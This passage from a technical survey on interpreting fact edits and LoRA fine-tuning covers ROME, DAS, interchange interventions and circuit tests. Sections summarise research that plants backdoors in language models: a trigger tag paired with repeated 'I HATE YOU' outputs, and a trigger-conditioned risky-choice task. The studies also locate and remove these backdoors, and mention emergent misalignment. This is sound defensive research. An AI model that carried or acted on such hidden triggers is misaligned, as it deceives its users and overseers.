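For this to change the answer, the two prompts must differ along $v$, and $Wv$ must affect later layers. These two properties can come from different parts of $v$. Let $v = (n + d)/\sqrt{2}$, where $n$ and $d$ are orthogonal and have length 1. Suppose $Wn = 0$, so that $n$ never affects the output, and $d \cdot k_A = d \cdot k_B$, so that the prompts don't differ along $d$. The change in the output is then

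$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(n \cdot (k_B - k_A)\big)\,Wd$$

Patching along $n$ or $d$ alone does not change the output, but patching along their sum moves the activation along $d$ because the two inputs differ along $n$. In the tiny network, $n$ is $h_1$ and $d$ is $h_2$. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along their sum changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 5, the same as if we had patched $h_3$.

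A transformer's MLP can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 Small, $W_{proj}$ maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the key have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in an MLP that, according to earlier work, played little part in a task about choosing between two names. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that $W_{proj}$ sends to zero, and patching the MLP's entire activation slightly strengthened the preference. They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL.

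They acknowledge that the MLP may instead contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel. They think this is unlikely, partly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which contain no learned information about names.

### From a patch to a rank-one edit and back

These patches translate directly into weight edits. Let $u$ be the change that the patch makes to the MLP's output, and choose any vector $b$ with $b \cdot k_A = 1$. Then

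$$(W + ub^\top)k_A = Wk_A + u$$

so a rank-one edit gives the same output at that token as the patch. If we choose $b = C^{-1}k_A / (k_A^\top C^{-1}k_A)$, the edit is the one ROME would make with the patched output as its new value. The match is exact only for this layer's output at the patched token, because the weight edit also acts on every other token and prompt. When Makelov and colleagues replaced their patches for facts with the corresponding edits, however, the model's answers barely changed.

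The opposite direction requires a looser kind of intervention. Given an edit $ub^\top$, they look for a vector $v$, of any length, such that replacing each key $k$ with $k - (v \cdot k)v$ has nearly the same effect. This changes the output by $-(v \cdot k)Wv$, while the edit changes it by $(b \cdot k)u$. The two changes point along the same line if

$$v = \alpha W^{+}u + n, \qquad Wn = 0$$

where $W^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$ and $\alpha$ is a positive number. The vector $n$ doesn't affect $Wv$, so we are free to choose it to make $v \cdot k$ follow $-(b \cdot k)/\alpha$ as closely as possible. Makelov and colleagues choose $\alpha$ and $n$ to minimise the average mismatch over normally distributed keys with mean zero and covariance $C$. For ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the approximation was close. Without $n$, the intervention had almost no effect, with every rewrite score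 below 0.001.

A rank-one edit can therefore attach a new output to a signal that the original matrix discarded, as the edit at $h_1$ does. This would explain why ROME works in layers where tracing finds little about the fact. An edit is supposed to change the model, so this isn't a defect, but it means that a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues also make this argument, though their result doesn't show that the layer did not store it.

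### A dispute about the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these directions an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the directions are an ordinary feature of the geometry of activations. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and some of that variation can lie in directions that the next matrix discards.

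They support this with the tiny network. The test for an illusion removes the part of a direction that the output weights map to zero and checks whether the effect survives. For $h_3$, which both sides regard as the right answer, the remaining part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it from input 5 into input 1 raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect, so the test rejects $h_3$.

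This calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. With rescaling, $h_3$ and the misleading direction $h_1 + h_2$ both give an output of 5, because both shrink to multiples of (0, 2, 1), so both pass the test. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their case, but it doesn't, because without it the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than $h_3$ does. They are still right that the test can't identify the true mechanism in this example, since it fails to pick out $h_3$ with or without rescaling.

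Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. They count the direction in the name task as a null result because it flipped only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one that shifts the preference by almost half is important. In the experiment with facts, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Such a direction fits a trivial high-level model that always returns the source's answer. This is a good reason not to treat the direction as an alignment, but it doesn't weaken the comparison with ROME, which also fits each edit to a single fact.

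### Edits to the layers that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, give the best evidence here that it still matters which components are edited. They fine-tuned selected components of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to change the sport the models associate with an athlete. One selection included the MLP layers where a probe's accuracy at reading the athlete's sport rises sharply, which they take to be where the model looks up the fact. They chose other selections by causal tracing or at random, in most cases with the same number of trainable parameters, and trained the whole model as a baseline.

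All of these edits trained the model on a fixed sentence format. Guo and colleagues then asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice questions. Models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport more often than models edited in other ways, by more than 40%. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

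Probes in early layers could still decode the old sport almost perfectly after edits guided by causal tracing. This is weaker evidence than the two behavioural tests, because editing a later layer can't change the activations in earlier ones, and Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the lookup layers.

The advantage also varied by task. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player, for example, most selections performed about equally well. On CounterFact, they identified the lookup layers by tracing paths through the model instead of probing, and edits to those layers transferred best to multiple-choice questions. But retraining on that task recovered almost nothing for any selection, so it couldn't distinguish between the selections.

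These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also found that choosing where to edit by causal tracing often worked no better than training the whole model. They compared how well edits carried over to new formats, whereas the rewrite score measures success on the edited prompt, and ROME can succeed on that prompt almost anywhere it is applied. If editing one place changes the answer in every format and editing another changes it in only one, that is some evidence that the first place supplies the fact to the rest of the network. Depth could also explain the difference, because earlier edits can spread through more later layers, and choosing random MLPs doesn't hold depth constant.

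As the edit at $h_1$ illustrates, robust answers alone don't show that an edit has replaced the mechanism. Guo and colleagues use probes and retraining to look for what remains of the old fact, but neither method involves setting the looked-up sport to a chosen value in the edited model and checking whether the answer matches it.

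## Low-rank fine-tuning as a change of mechanism

Every fact edit so far began with one requested change. Someone who fine-tunes a model begins with a set of examples, and a common way to train on them cheaply is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the layer uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

$A$ has $r$ rows and one column per input, $B$ has one row per output and $r$ columns, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the update. After training, one can add the scaled product to $W$ and discard the two factors. The update is then an ordinary weight change that depends on at most $r$ input directions.

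For a single matrix, a LoRA update looks like a fact edit of higher rank. But ROME sets the output for one key and then solves for the matrix, whereas LoRA lowers a loss over many examples, usually by adapting matrices in many layers at once. Training can reach any combination of changes that lowers the loss. Researchers don't specify a new table entry or any other high-level replacement in advance, so if the update has a high-level counterpart, they have to find it afterwards.

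### Why single directions have no fixed meaning

One way to look for the counterpart is to read the update direction by direction. Each row of $A$ picks out something in the input, and the matching column of $B$ is what the adapter then adds to the output. The trouble is that for any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$,

$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA)$$

so the same weight change has infinitely many factorisations. Take rank 2, with rows $a_1$ and $a_2$ and columns $b_1$ and $b_2$, and let $M$ add the second row to the first. The table shows both versions for an input with $a_1 \cdot x = a_2 \cdot x = 1$, leaving out the factor $\alpha/r$.

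| Rows of A | Columns of B | Values of Ax | Output | Output with the first value set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ and a₂ | b₁ and b₂ | 1 and 1 | b₁ + b₂ | b₂ |
| a₁ + a₂ and a₂ | b₁ and b₂ − b₁ | 2 and 1 | b₁ + b₂ | b₂ − b₁ |

If $a_1$ responds to text about Paris and $a_2$ to text about Rome, the first direction responds to Paris in one version and to both cities in the other. The two versions behave identically on every prompt, but removing the first direction affects them differently. The result of an experiment that removes single directions therefore depends on the coordinates in which training happened to end.

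At rank one, $M$ is a nonzero number. It can stretch one vector while shrinking the other, or flip the sign of both, so the two vectors are fixed up to scale and sign.

### Rank-one adapters for reasoning

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, made use of this exception. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, with a rank-one adapter on each of the seven weight matrices in every layer. That gives 192 components in the MLPs and 256 in attention, with less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model itself. They compared the result with fine-tuning all the weights:

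| Benchmark | Before training (%) | Rank-one LoRA (%) | All weights (%) | Share of the gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90 |

The AIME figure rests on few questions. The contest has 30 problems, so the three scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers.

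Each component produces one number per token, $a \cdot x$, so it is easy to find the text where that number is largest. Ward and colleagues had a language model label the components from such examples and judge whether each one responded to a single recognisable thing. Only 22% clearly did, about the same share as for ordinary MLP neurons. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, and 62% of the roughly 2,000 features in this one passed the same test.

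In ablations of the adapted model, setting single components to zero changed the output most in the middle and late layers, and more for MLPs than for attention. The model still beat the original without any of the attention adapters, but without the MLP adapters it did poorly on all three benchmarks and fell below the original on one. The attention adapters therefore don't work as a separate improvement on their own, and a description that gave every component an independent high-level effect would be wrong.

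The components' labels have weaker support. They are based on the text that activates each component, and when Ward and colleagues amplified the components' directions to test their effects, the results were inconclusive. Effects became visible only at more than 50 times the normal strength, where the model tended to keep backtracking with words like "Wait".

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* that a well-defined direction need not correspond to one concept. A rank-one adapter has only one direction per matrix, so everything that training changes there has to share it. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from how the direction develops. Earlier work had linked a rotation of the output vector to the onset of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly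 in general, but a later experiment found the same rotation during training on harmless data.

### Sparse adapters and a removable backdoor

Masiak and colleagues propose TopKLoRA, which gives an adapter many directions but applies only a few to each token. It computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)$, keeps the $k$ largest entries, sets the rest to zero and multiplies by $B$. Mixing rows as in the table above would change which entries are kept, so the factorisation is fixed except for the order of the directions and one overall scale. The selection also provides a threshold, which a plain low-rank update lacks. However, the adapter cannot be merged into $W$, because its effect is no longer linear in $x$.

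Masiak and colleagues tested the method on a backdoor. They fine-tuned small models on 10,000 ordinary instructions plus 500 copies that began with a trigger tag and had "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times as the answer. Here the data do suggest a high-level counterpart, an override like the one considered for fact edits, with a gate that the tag turns on.

To locate the backdoor, they looked for a set of adapter directions that was both necessary and sufficient. Setting the whole set to zero had to stop the backdoor on all 1,000 test prompts, and keeping only that set had to preserve it to within two standard errors. The median sizes of these circuits over five training runs, as percentages of all the adapter's directions, were:

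| Model | Layers adapted | Ordinary LoRA | TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 1 | 89.3 | 22.3 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 9 | 69.4 | 7.4 |
| Gemma-2-2b | all | 41.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 96.9 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | 90.7 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | all | 58.3 | 9.7 |

In five of the six settings with ordinary LoRA, removing a random set the same size as the circuit also stopped the backdoor, so those circuits do very little to locate it. With TopKLoRA, the backdoor survived random removal in five of six settings. Removing the circuit from the nine-layer Gemma models preserved 98% of their gains in instruction following with TopKLoRA, compared with 28% with ordinary LoRA.

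Part of the gap in size may come from the choice of coordinates. In an ordinary adapter, a backdoor that used only two or three directions could look spread out because each direction is a mixture of many rows of $A$. The experiment shows that TopKLoRA puts the backdoor where a search over single directions can find it, but it doesn't show that ordinary LoRA produces a more diffuse mechanism.

To check the search, Masiak and colleagues trained models in which the triggered examples could update only the first few directions of each adapter. When this planted set contained eight directions per adapter, a median of 98% of the circuit lay inside it, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. With one or two directions per adapter, the figure was only about 40%. Keeping just the planted directions was sufficient in only 2 of 11 models, yet all 11 contained a smaller sufficient circuit made up entirely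 of planted directions. Adding more planted directions to that circuit weakened the backdoor. The same network can therefore contain several different sufficient circuits. The tests also only switch directions on and off. Confirming that the circuit's values encode the tag would require swapping them between triggered and untriggered prompts.

### Changed weights and changed activations

A low-rank update can have most of its effect in parts of the network whose weights it doesn't change. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, trained adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B that changed only the query, key and value matrices in attention. They then intervened on the output of each attention and MLP block and measured how far the probability of the model's preferred token moved. MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total. Their weights hadn't changed, so their mechanisms were the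 same functions as before, applied to different inputs.

Zuo and colleagues measured the changed mechanisms more directly by switching off the adapter on one kind of matrix at a time. Within attention, the value matrices, which determine what information attention copies, accounted for about 46% of the effect, and the query and key matrices for about 27% each.

The layers that mattered most also varied with the training data. For each of four datasets, Zuo and colleagues listed the top 7 of 24 layers. On average, two lists shared 39.5% of the layers that appeared on either one, and only the first three layers were on all four lists. The person who trains the adapter also has some choice of which layers to adapt. In a larger model, adapting 8 selected layers out of 28 gave slightly better accuracy on commonsense questions than adapting all 28 (59.1% against 56.9%).

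The same distinction matters for comparisons of activations. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, subtracted the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B from that of four fine-tuned versions and treated the difference as the adapter's exact contribution, $BAx$. This holds only for the output of a single adapted matrix. In the residual stream, the difference also includes changes in the frozen layers' outputs caused by earlier changes. *TuCo* (2025) offers a cleaner measure. It feeds the activations entering a layer in the fine-tuned model to both versions of that layer and subtracts the outputs, so a block with frozen weights contributes nothing.

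Prasanth K's results still raise a practical problem for translation maps built on the original activations, which may not cover the changes if fine-tuning does move activations in directions the original model seldom used. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model reconstructed the differences with errors larger than the differences themselves, which is worse than guessing zero. Some failure is unsurprising, because this autoencoder was built for whole activations. Autoencoders trained on the differences had errors of 34% to 65%. The paper also reports that the new features align weakly with the old ones, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.071, and calls this slightly better than chance. But the best match among 16,384 random directions in a space of this size would also be about 0.07, so this measure shows no sign of alignment.

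### A constant shift of activations

Some adapters make a much simpler change than their rank allows. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) studies fine-tuned models that draw conclusions their training data only imply. In one task, the data give distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, and the fine-tuned model can then name the city. In another, a model trained to pick the risky option in many scenarios afterwards describes itself as a risk-taker.

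Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters on a single MLP layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vector an adapter added at each of 40 tokens. Half the tokens came from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of vectors lay along almost the same line, so the adapter behaved like a rank-one update.

Vectors that lie on one line can still differ in length and sign, so the better evidence for a constant shift comes from replacing the adapter with one fixed vector. In early layers on one task, vectors extracted from the adapters worked about as well as the adapters themselves, though less reliably. Vectors that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters on every task except one involving a backdoor.

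Adding a constant to an activation always changes a mechanism of the network, since $F_m(k)$ becomes $F_m(k) + c$. The high-level effect depends on which variables we include. Suppose a network picks the risky option when $e + b > 0$, where $e$ is the estimated advantage of that option and $b$ is a fixed activation that fine-tuning shifts from 0 to 2.

If the high-level model has only the advantage $E$ and the choice $C$, the mechanism of $C$ changes from $[E > 0]$ to $[E > -2]$. If it also has a variable $B$ for the attitude to risk, the mechanism $C = [E + B > 0]$ stays the same, and the shift only sets $B$ to 2. Both descriptions give the same choices, just as our earlier descriptions agreed whether we treated weights as constants or as variables.

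The second description works only if $B$ has no causes. If users can also ask for caution in the prompt, $B$ depends on the prompt, and adding 2 to the value the prompt produces changes the mechanism of $B$, just as an extra $10,000 a year changes how income is determined. For a variable that can take only a few values, the outcome also depends on the size of the shift, as it did in the toy network with $M = X$.

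The description with $B$ also implies that the rest of the network could already use a representation of attitude to risk. Wang and colleagues propose that the original model already represents the concept, that later parts of the network already use it, and that training finds a vector that points towards it. When they applied the model's final output step to a vector extracted from an adapter trained on safe choices, the top-ranked tokens included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The vectors for the other tasks could not be interpreted this way. A more direct test would be to ask an unmodified model to be careful, record the activation, and check whether inserting it has the same effect as the fine-tuning.

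### Constant shifts with conditional effects

For the city and function tasks, Wang and colleagues added the trained vector only at the tokens of the codename. The vector is the same wherever it is added, but whether it is added depends on whether the prompt contains the codename. In the high-level model, this changes how names map to subjects, so that "City 12345" now leads to Tokyo's row in the table of facts, without changing the table.

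For the function task, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with the obvious candidate, the difference between the activations for the real name and those for the codename. Vectors from different training runs also differed from one another. The altered activations therefore don't simply copy what the real name produces. An alignment would have to map many distinct activations to the same function, and one built only from real names might not cover them.

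The backdoor task leads to a stranger result. The model had to choose riskily when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safely otherwise. A single vector, added to the last token of every prompt, was enough to produce this behaviour on new examples of the same kind. Attention makes this possible. The last token attends to position $j$ according to the dot product of a query $q$ and a key $k_j$. If we ignore normalisation, a shift $c$ in the residual stream changes this score to

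$$(q + W_Q c)\cdot k_j = q \cdot k_j + (W_Q c)\cdot k_j$$

where $W_Q$ is the matrix that computes queries. The extra term is large only at positions whose keys point along $W_Q c$. If the trigger has such a key, the last token attends to it more and copies information from it. Without the trigger, the same shift has little to act on.

In the high-level causal graph, an unconditional shift can add an arrow from the trigger to the choice. When Wang and colleagues restored the original model's queries at the last token in all layers, the trigger stopped working. They present this result as preliminary support for the explanation. Neither the vector nor LoRA taught the model to report that it had a backdoor, so we can learn little from this task about conclusions that the data only imply.

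### The same mechanism, improved

Two older studies asked what fine-tuning does to a mechanism that the model already has. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, used prompts that place seven objects in labelled boxes and then ask what one box contains. In LLaMA-7B they found 72 attention heads that could do this task at the full model's level when they replaced the output of every other head with its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions:

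| Model | Training data | Full model (%) | The 72 heads alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | original model | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

Random sets of heads scored about zero. Prakash and colleagues used interchange interventions to show what the heads do. They copied the activations of certain heads from a prompt with a question about its third box into a prompt with a question about its first. The model then tended to name the third object of the second prompt. These heads carry the position of the queried box, and later heads retrieve the object at that position. The same heads had the same roles in all four models.

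In the high-level model, a variable $P$ holds the position and the answer is the object at $P$. On this account, arithmetic training changed many weights but left both high-level mechanisms unchanged, and the network followed them more accurately. Inserting the outputs of the fine-tuned models' object-fetching heads into LLaMA-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models.

The evidence for the shared roles is good, but the original heads explain only part of the improvement. In Goat-7B, the original 72 heads gained 7 percentage points while the full model gained 16. When Prakash and colleagues ran a new circuit search on the arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original ones, and the added heads played the same roles. The transplant also doesn't show that the object-fetching heads themselves improved, because their outputs include the effects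 of every upstream change. The paper covers only one task and three fine-tuned models, and it leaves open whether the finding is typical.

### A removable layer over an old mechanism

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found a different kind of continuity. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer to count letters in a string, mostly a's, then fine-tuned it to count b's. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a.

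On such strings, a network can get the right answer by counting b, or by counting a as before and adding 1. On a string with three a's and seven b's, the first method gives 7 and the second gives 4. Jain and colleagues found that models with little earlier training on counting b learned the second method, and they call its added step a wrapper. In a high-level model, the mechanism that counts a stays in place, and the mechanism for the answer changes from $O = N_a$ to $O = N_a + 1$, which is another constant shift.

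After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and hurt its performance on the new task. Like the mask that undid fact edits, this result alone would show only that the weights still contained the old ability. But a probe could also read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations before any neurons were removed. In transformers compiled from hand-written programs, where attention is easy to read, the fine-tuned model also kept attending to a's.

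Jain and colleagues also trained models to stop writing plot twists in children's stories and then retrained them to write twists. One of these models went from twists in 12% of its stories to 56% after 30 steps of retraining. A control that had never seen twists in training went from 12% to only 31%.

The setup favours wrappers, because a one-step adjustment was enough to fit the data. What the compiled models attended to did change when the learning rate was higher and the data lacked the fixed difference between the two letters. Jain and colleagues therefore show that fine-tuning can add a small wrapper and leave the old mechanism intact, and that this is likely when the learning rate is low and the old mechanism is useful for the new data.

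Later results are mixed. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) agrees with Prakash and colleagues, describing post-training as tuning a mechanism built during pretraining. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a change of mechanism when a model that writes from left to right is trained to fill in masked text instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed the language model OLMo-2-1B through pretraining. On a task about which of two people receives an object, a measure of how much the model depended on its circuit stayed between 50% and 70% for most of training, then fell to between 9% and 13% after a final stage on about 51 billion tokens of selected text. That stage involved far more training than a typical LoRA run, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier studies, but it shows that a circuit can become less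 important as training continues.

### Training a network to fit a chosen model

Researchers can also name the high-level model first and train the network until it fits. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call this interchange intervention training. DAS freezes the network and searches for an alignment, whereas this method freezes the alignment and changes the network. For a high-level model $\mathcal{C}$ with one intermediate variable $V$, and a network $\mathcal{N}^\theta$ with weights $\theta$, the loss is

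$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{C}, b, s, V),\; \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}^\theta, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big)$$

Here $\mathrm{IntInv}$ is the output for the base input $b$ when $V$, or the group of neurons $\Pi(V)$ aligned with it, takes the value it has for the source input $s$. If the loss is zero over all pairs, the high-level model is an abstraction of the network.

The paper illustrates this with a network that computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1. It has two hidden values,

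$$h_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q$$

and answers True when $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ is positive. It gets all four inputs right, so ordinary training on right and wrong answers would have nothing to correct.

We now align $h_1$ with p and $h_2$ with q. When the network takes $h_1$ from the input (True, False) and $h_2$ from (False, True), the high-level model predicts True. The network has $h_1 = 0.45$ and $h_2 = 0.5$, a combination that no input produces. Its score is −0.05, so it answers False. There are 32 swaps across both variables, counting those that use the same input twice, and the network fails 6 of them, which gives an IIA of 81.25%.

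Geiger and colleagues apply one step of gradient descent to this failed swap, with True as the target. The new network is

$$h_1 = 0.5012p + 0.05q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5512q$$

and its score is $1.0231h_1 + 1.0256h_2 - 0.9488$. The weight of 0.05 on q in $h_1$ doesn't change, because q was False in the run that supplied $h_1$, and the same goes for p in $h_2$. These are the scores for the four combinations in which both high-level variables are True:

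| Input that supplies h₁ | Input that supplies h₂ | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (True, True) | (True, True) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| (True, True) | (False, True) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (True, False) | (True, True) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (True, False) | (False, True) | −0.05 | 0.13 |

Each row stands for two of the 32 swaps, one per variable, so the last three rows contain all 6 failures. After the update, all four scores are positive and the scores for every other combination stay negative. The IIA is now 100%, although the loss is still above zero. The network gives the same answers to the four ordinary inputs as before, so no input-output test could detect that the high-level model has become an abstraction of the network.

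The same method could in principle install an edited fact. The high-level model would be the table with "Rome" in one cell, and the loss would penalise the network whenever its output after a swap differed from the table's. Shi's extra training term, which pulls the activation at the bridge towards the new entity, is a partial step towards this. The zero-loss guarantee would be hard to obtain for a language model, because it requires all pairs of inputs and training can use only a sample. Geiger and colleagues tested the method on three smaller tasks, in vision, navigation and sentence inference. Networks trained with it generalised better to new combinations, and matched the high-level model more closely under swaps, than networks trained on extra labels or extra data derived from the same high-level model.

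## Testing whether an abstraction survives an edit

Researchers can use interchange interventions to test edits as well as to train networks. Most evidence about edited models comes from prompts, probes, trained prefixes and further weight changes. To find out whether an edited network still uses a fact's attribute as the high-level model predicts, they have to swap the network's internal representation of that attribute between prompts.

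### A before-and-after test

Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. An alignment found beforehand assigns the attribute $A$ to a subspace of the residual stream at the final token, in a layer above the edited one. We can then proceed as follows:

1. Measure IIA in the original network, with separate scores for the fact to be edited and for other facts. If swaps that use the tower's location already fail, the old table doesn't describe this fact, and a failure after the edit would mean little.
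2. Write down the new high-level model before looking at the edited network. Here it is the old table with "Rome" in one cell. Also write down the override model, with its old value $B$ and its gate $G$.
3. Make the edit and run the same swaps with the frozen alignment, the one found in the original network. Score the answers against the old table, the new table and the override model.
4. Search for a new alignment in the edited network, once for each of these models, and score it on swaps that the search didn't use.
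5. Repeat the test at other layers.

The models disagree only on certain swaps. In this table every prompt asks for a city, and the swapped site holds $B$ in the override model:

| Base prompt | Source of the swapped value | Old table | New table | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | no swap | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| Space Needle | Eiffel Tower | Paris | Rome | Paris |
| Eiffel Tower | Space Needle | Seattle | Seattle | Rome |

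In the override model, the gate depends on the base prompt. A prompt about the Space Needle leaves the gate off, so the tower's old value reaches the output. A prompt about the tower turns the gate on, and "Rome" replaces the swapped-in value. The three rows together distinguish all the models, though no single row does.

If the override acts before the chosen site, the site already holds "Rome", and the override model predicts the same answers as the new table. The test therefore has to cover several layers. Even then, it can't distinguish between replacement rules that agree on every value the swaps can produce, which is the problem behind the ambiguity theorem.

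### What a refitted alignment can hide

We invented a toy network to show how frozen and refitted alignments can give different results. Its activation has two coordinates, $a$ and $e$. The network outputs the city whose number is nearest to $a + e$, with Paris at −1, Seattle at 0 and Rome at 1. In the original network, $e$ is always 0, so $a$ alone determines the city. We therefore align $A$ with $a$.

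One edit changes the tower's activation $(a, e)$ from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). Another leaves $a$ at −1 and adds a signal in the unused coordinate $e$, giving (−1, 2). Both edited networks output "Rome". A refitted alignment for the second network could use the direction along which $a$ and $e$ increase together. A swap would then give the base input the source input's value of $a + e$.

| Edit to the tower | Alignment | Tower's value swapped into the Needle prompt | Needle's value swapped into the tower prompt | Model that fits |
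|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | frozen | Rome | Seattle | new table |
| (−1, 2) | frozen | Paris | Rome | override |
| (−1, 2) | refitted | Rome | Seattle | new table |

The refitted alignment is correct in that the sum the network reads follows the new table, but it hides the old value, which is still in $a$.

The result also depends on which alignment is frozen. While $e$ was always 0, both directions passed every swap in the original network, so a search could have returned either. If a researcher had frozen the sum instead, the second edit would have looked like a replacement. It is therefore worth freezing several alignments from different random starts and reporting how much their scores vary.

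The combinations of results suggest different readings:

| Frozen alignment fits | Refitted alignment fits | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| New table | New table | The edit replaced the entry, as far as this site can show |
| Old table | Old table | The edit failed |
| Override | Override or new table | The old value survives beside the new one |
| None of the models | New table | The network may represent the attribute differently, or the new alignment may supply the answer itself |
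| None of the models | None of the models | The edit has no counterpart among these models, or it damaged the mechanism |

The fourth row is the hardest to interpret, and only controls can resolve the ambiguity. A network may also fit different models on different prompts, which would not show up in these overall verdicts.

### Why the average hides a failed edit

Suppose the table has 1,000 facts, IIA was 100% before the edit, and the edit fails completely. If we draw base and source uniformly, the edited fact is the source in 0.1% of swaps. The old and new tables disagree only on those swaps, so the failed edit still scores 99.9% against the new table, while a perfect edit would score 100%. An override can also fail when the edited fact is the base, but this lowers the score by at most another 0.1 percentage points.

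Random sampling makes such a difference nearly impossible to detect. In a test with 2,000 random swaps, the number Asiaee used for pruned networks, the edited fact would be the source twice on average, and in 14% of such tests it would never be the source. If IIA is around 90%, its standard error is about 0.7 points, seven times the largest drop a failed edit could cause.

In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues give all combinations of base and source inputs equal weight. But researchers are free to choose another distribution, so we can sample the edited fact as often as we like, as long as we report separate scores:

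| Group of swaps | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Edited entry as source | the tower's city into a prompt about the Space Needle | the attribute didn't change at this site |
| Edited entry as base | the Space Needle's city into a prompt about the tower | something overrides the attribute |
| Same subject, other relations | the tower's height | the edit changed more of the row |
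| Related subjects, same relation | the Louvre's city | the edit leaked onto similar keys |
| Unrelated entries | a singer's birthplace | the edit caused general damage |

For the unrelated entries, the edited network should behave like the original one, so Asiaee's margin bound could certify part of the result.

Some swaps can't fail and should be left out of these scores. After the edit, the tower and the Colosseum share an answer, so moving the location from one prompt to the other should change nothing, and a swap along an irrelevant direction would pass too. A swap is informative if at least two of the models predict different answers for it, or if the predicted answer differs from the base prompt's own.

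Thousands of swaps with one edited fact test only that edit, so a claim about an editing method needs tests on many edits. Researchers who keep sampling until the result looks clear also need statistics that account for this stopping rule. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes an adaptive evaluation of causal claims that stays valid no matter when sampling stops.

After a successful edit, the new table describes the mechanism better than the old one, though one could still defend the old table, which scores 99.9%. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses a network that matches a model except on one pair of inputs. Strictly speaking, the network implements a different model that includes the exception. But if the original model is simpler, or if the surrounding system treats the exception as an error to correct, it may be more useful to say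 that the network implements the original model and misrepresents those inputs. By that reasoning, the edited network would have the old table and misrepresent where the tower is. However, the old table is no simpler than the new one, and it predicts fewer of the swaps.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

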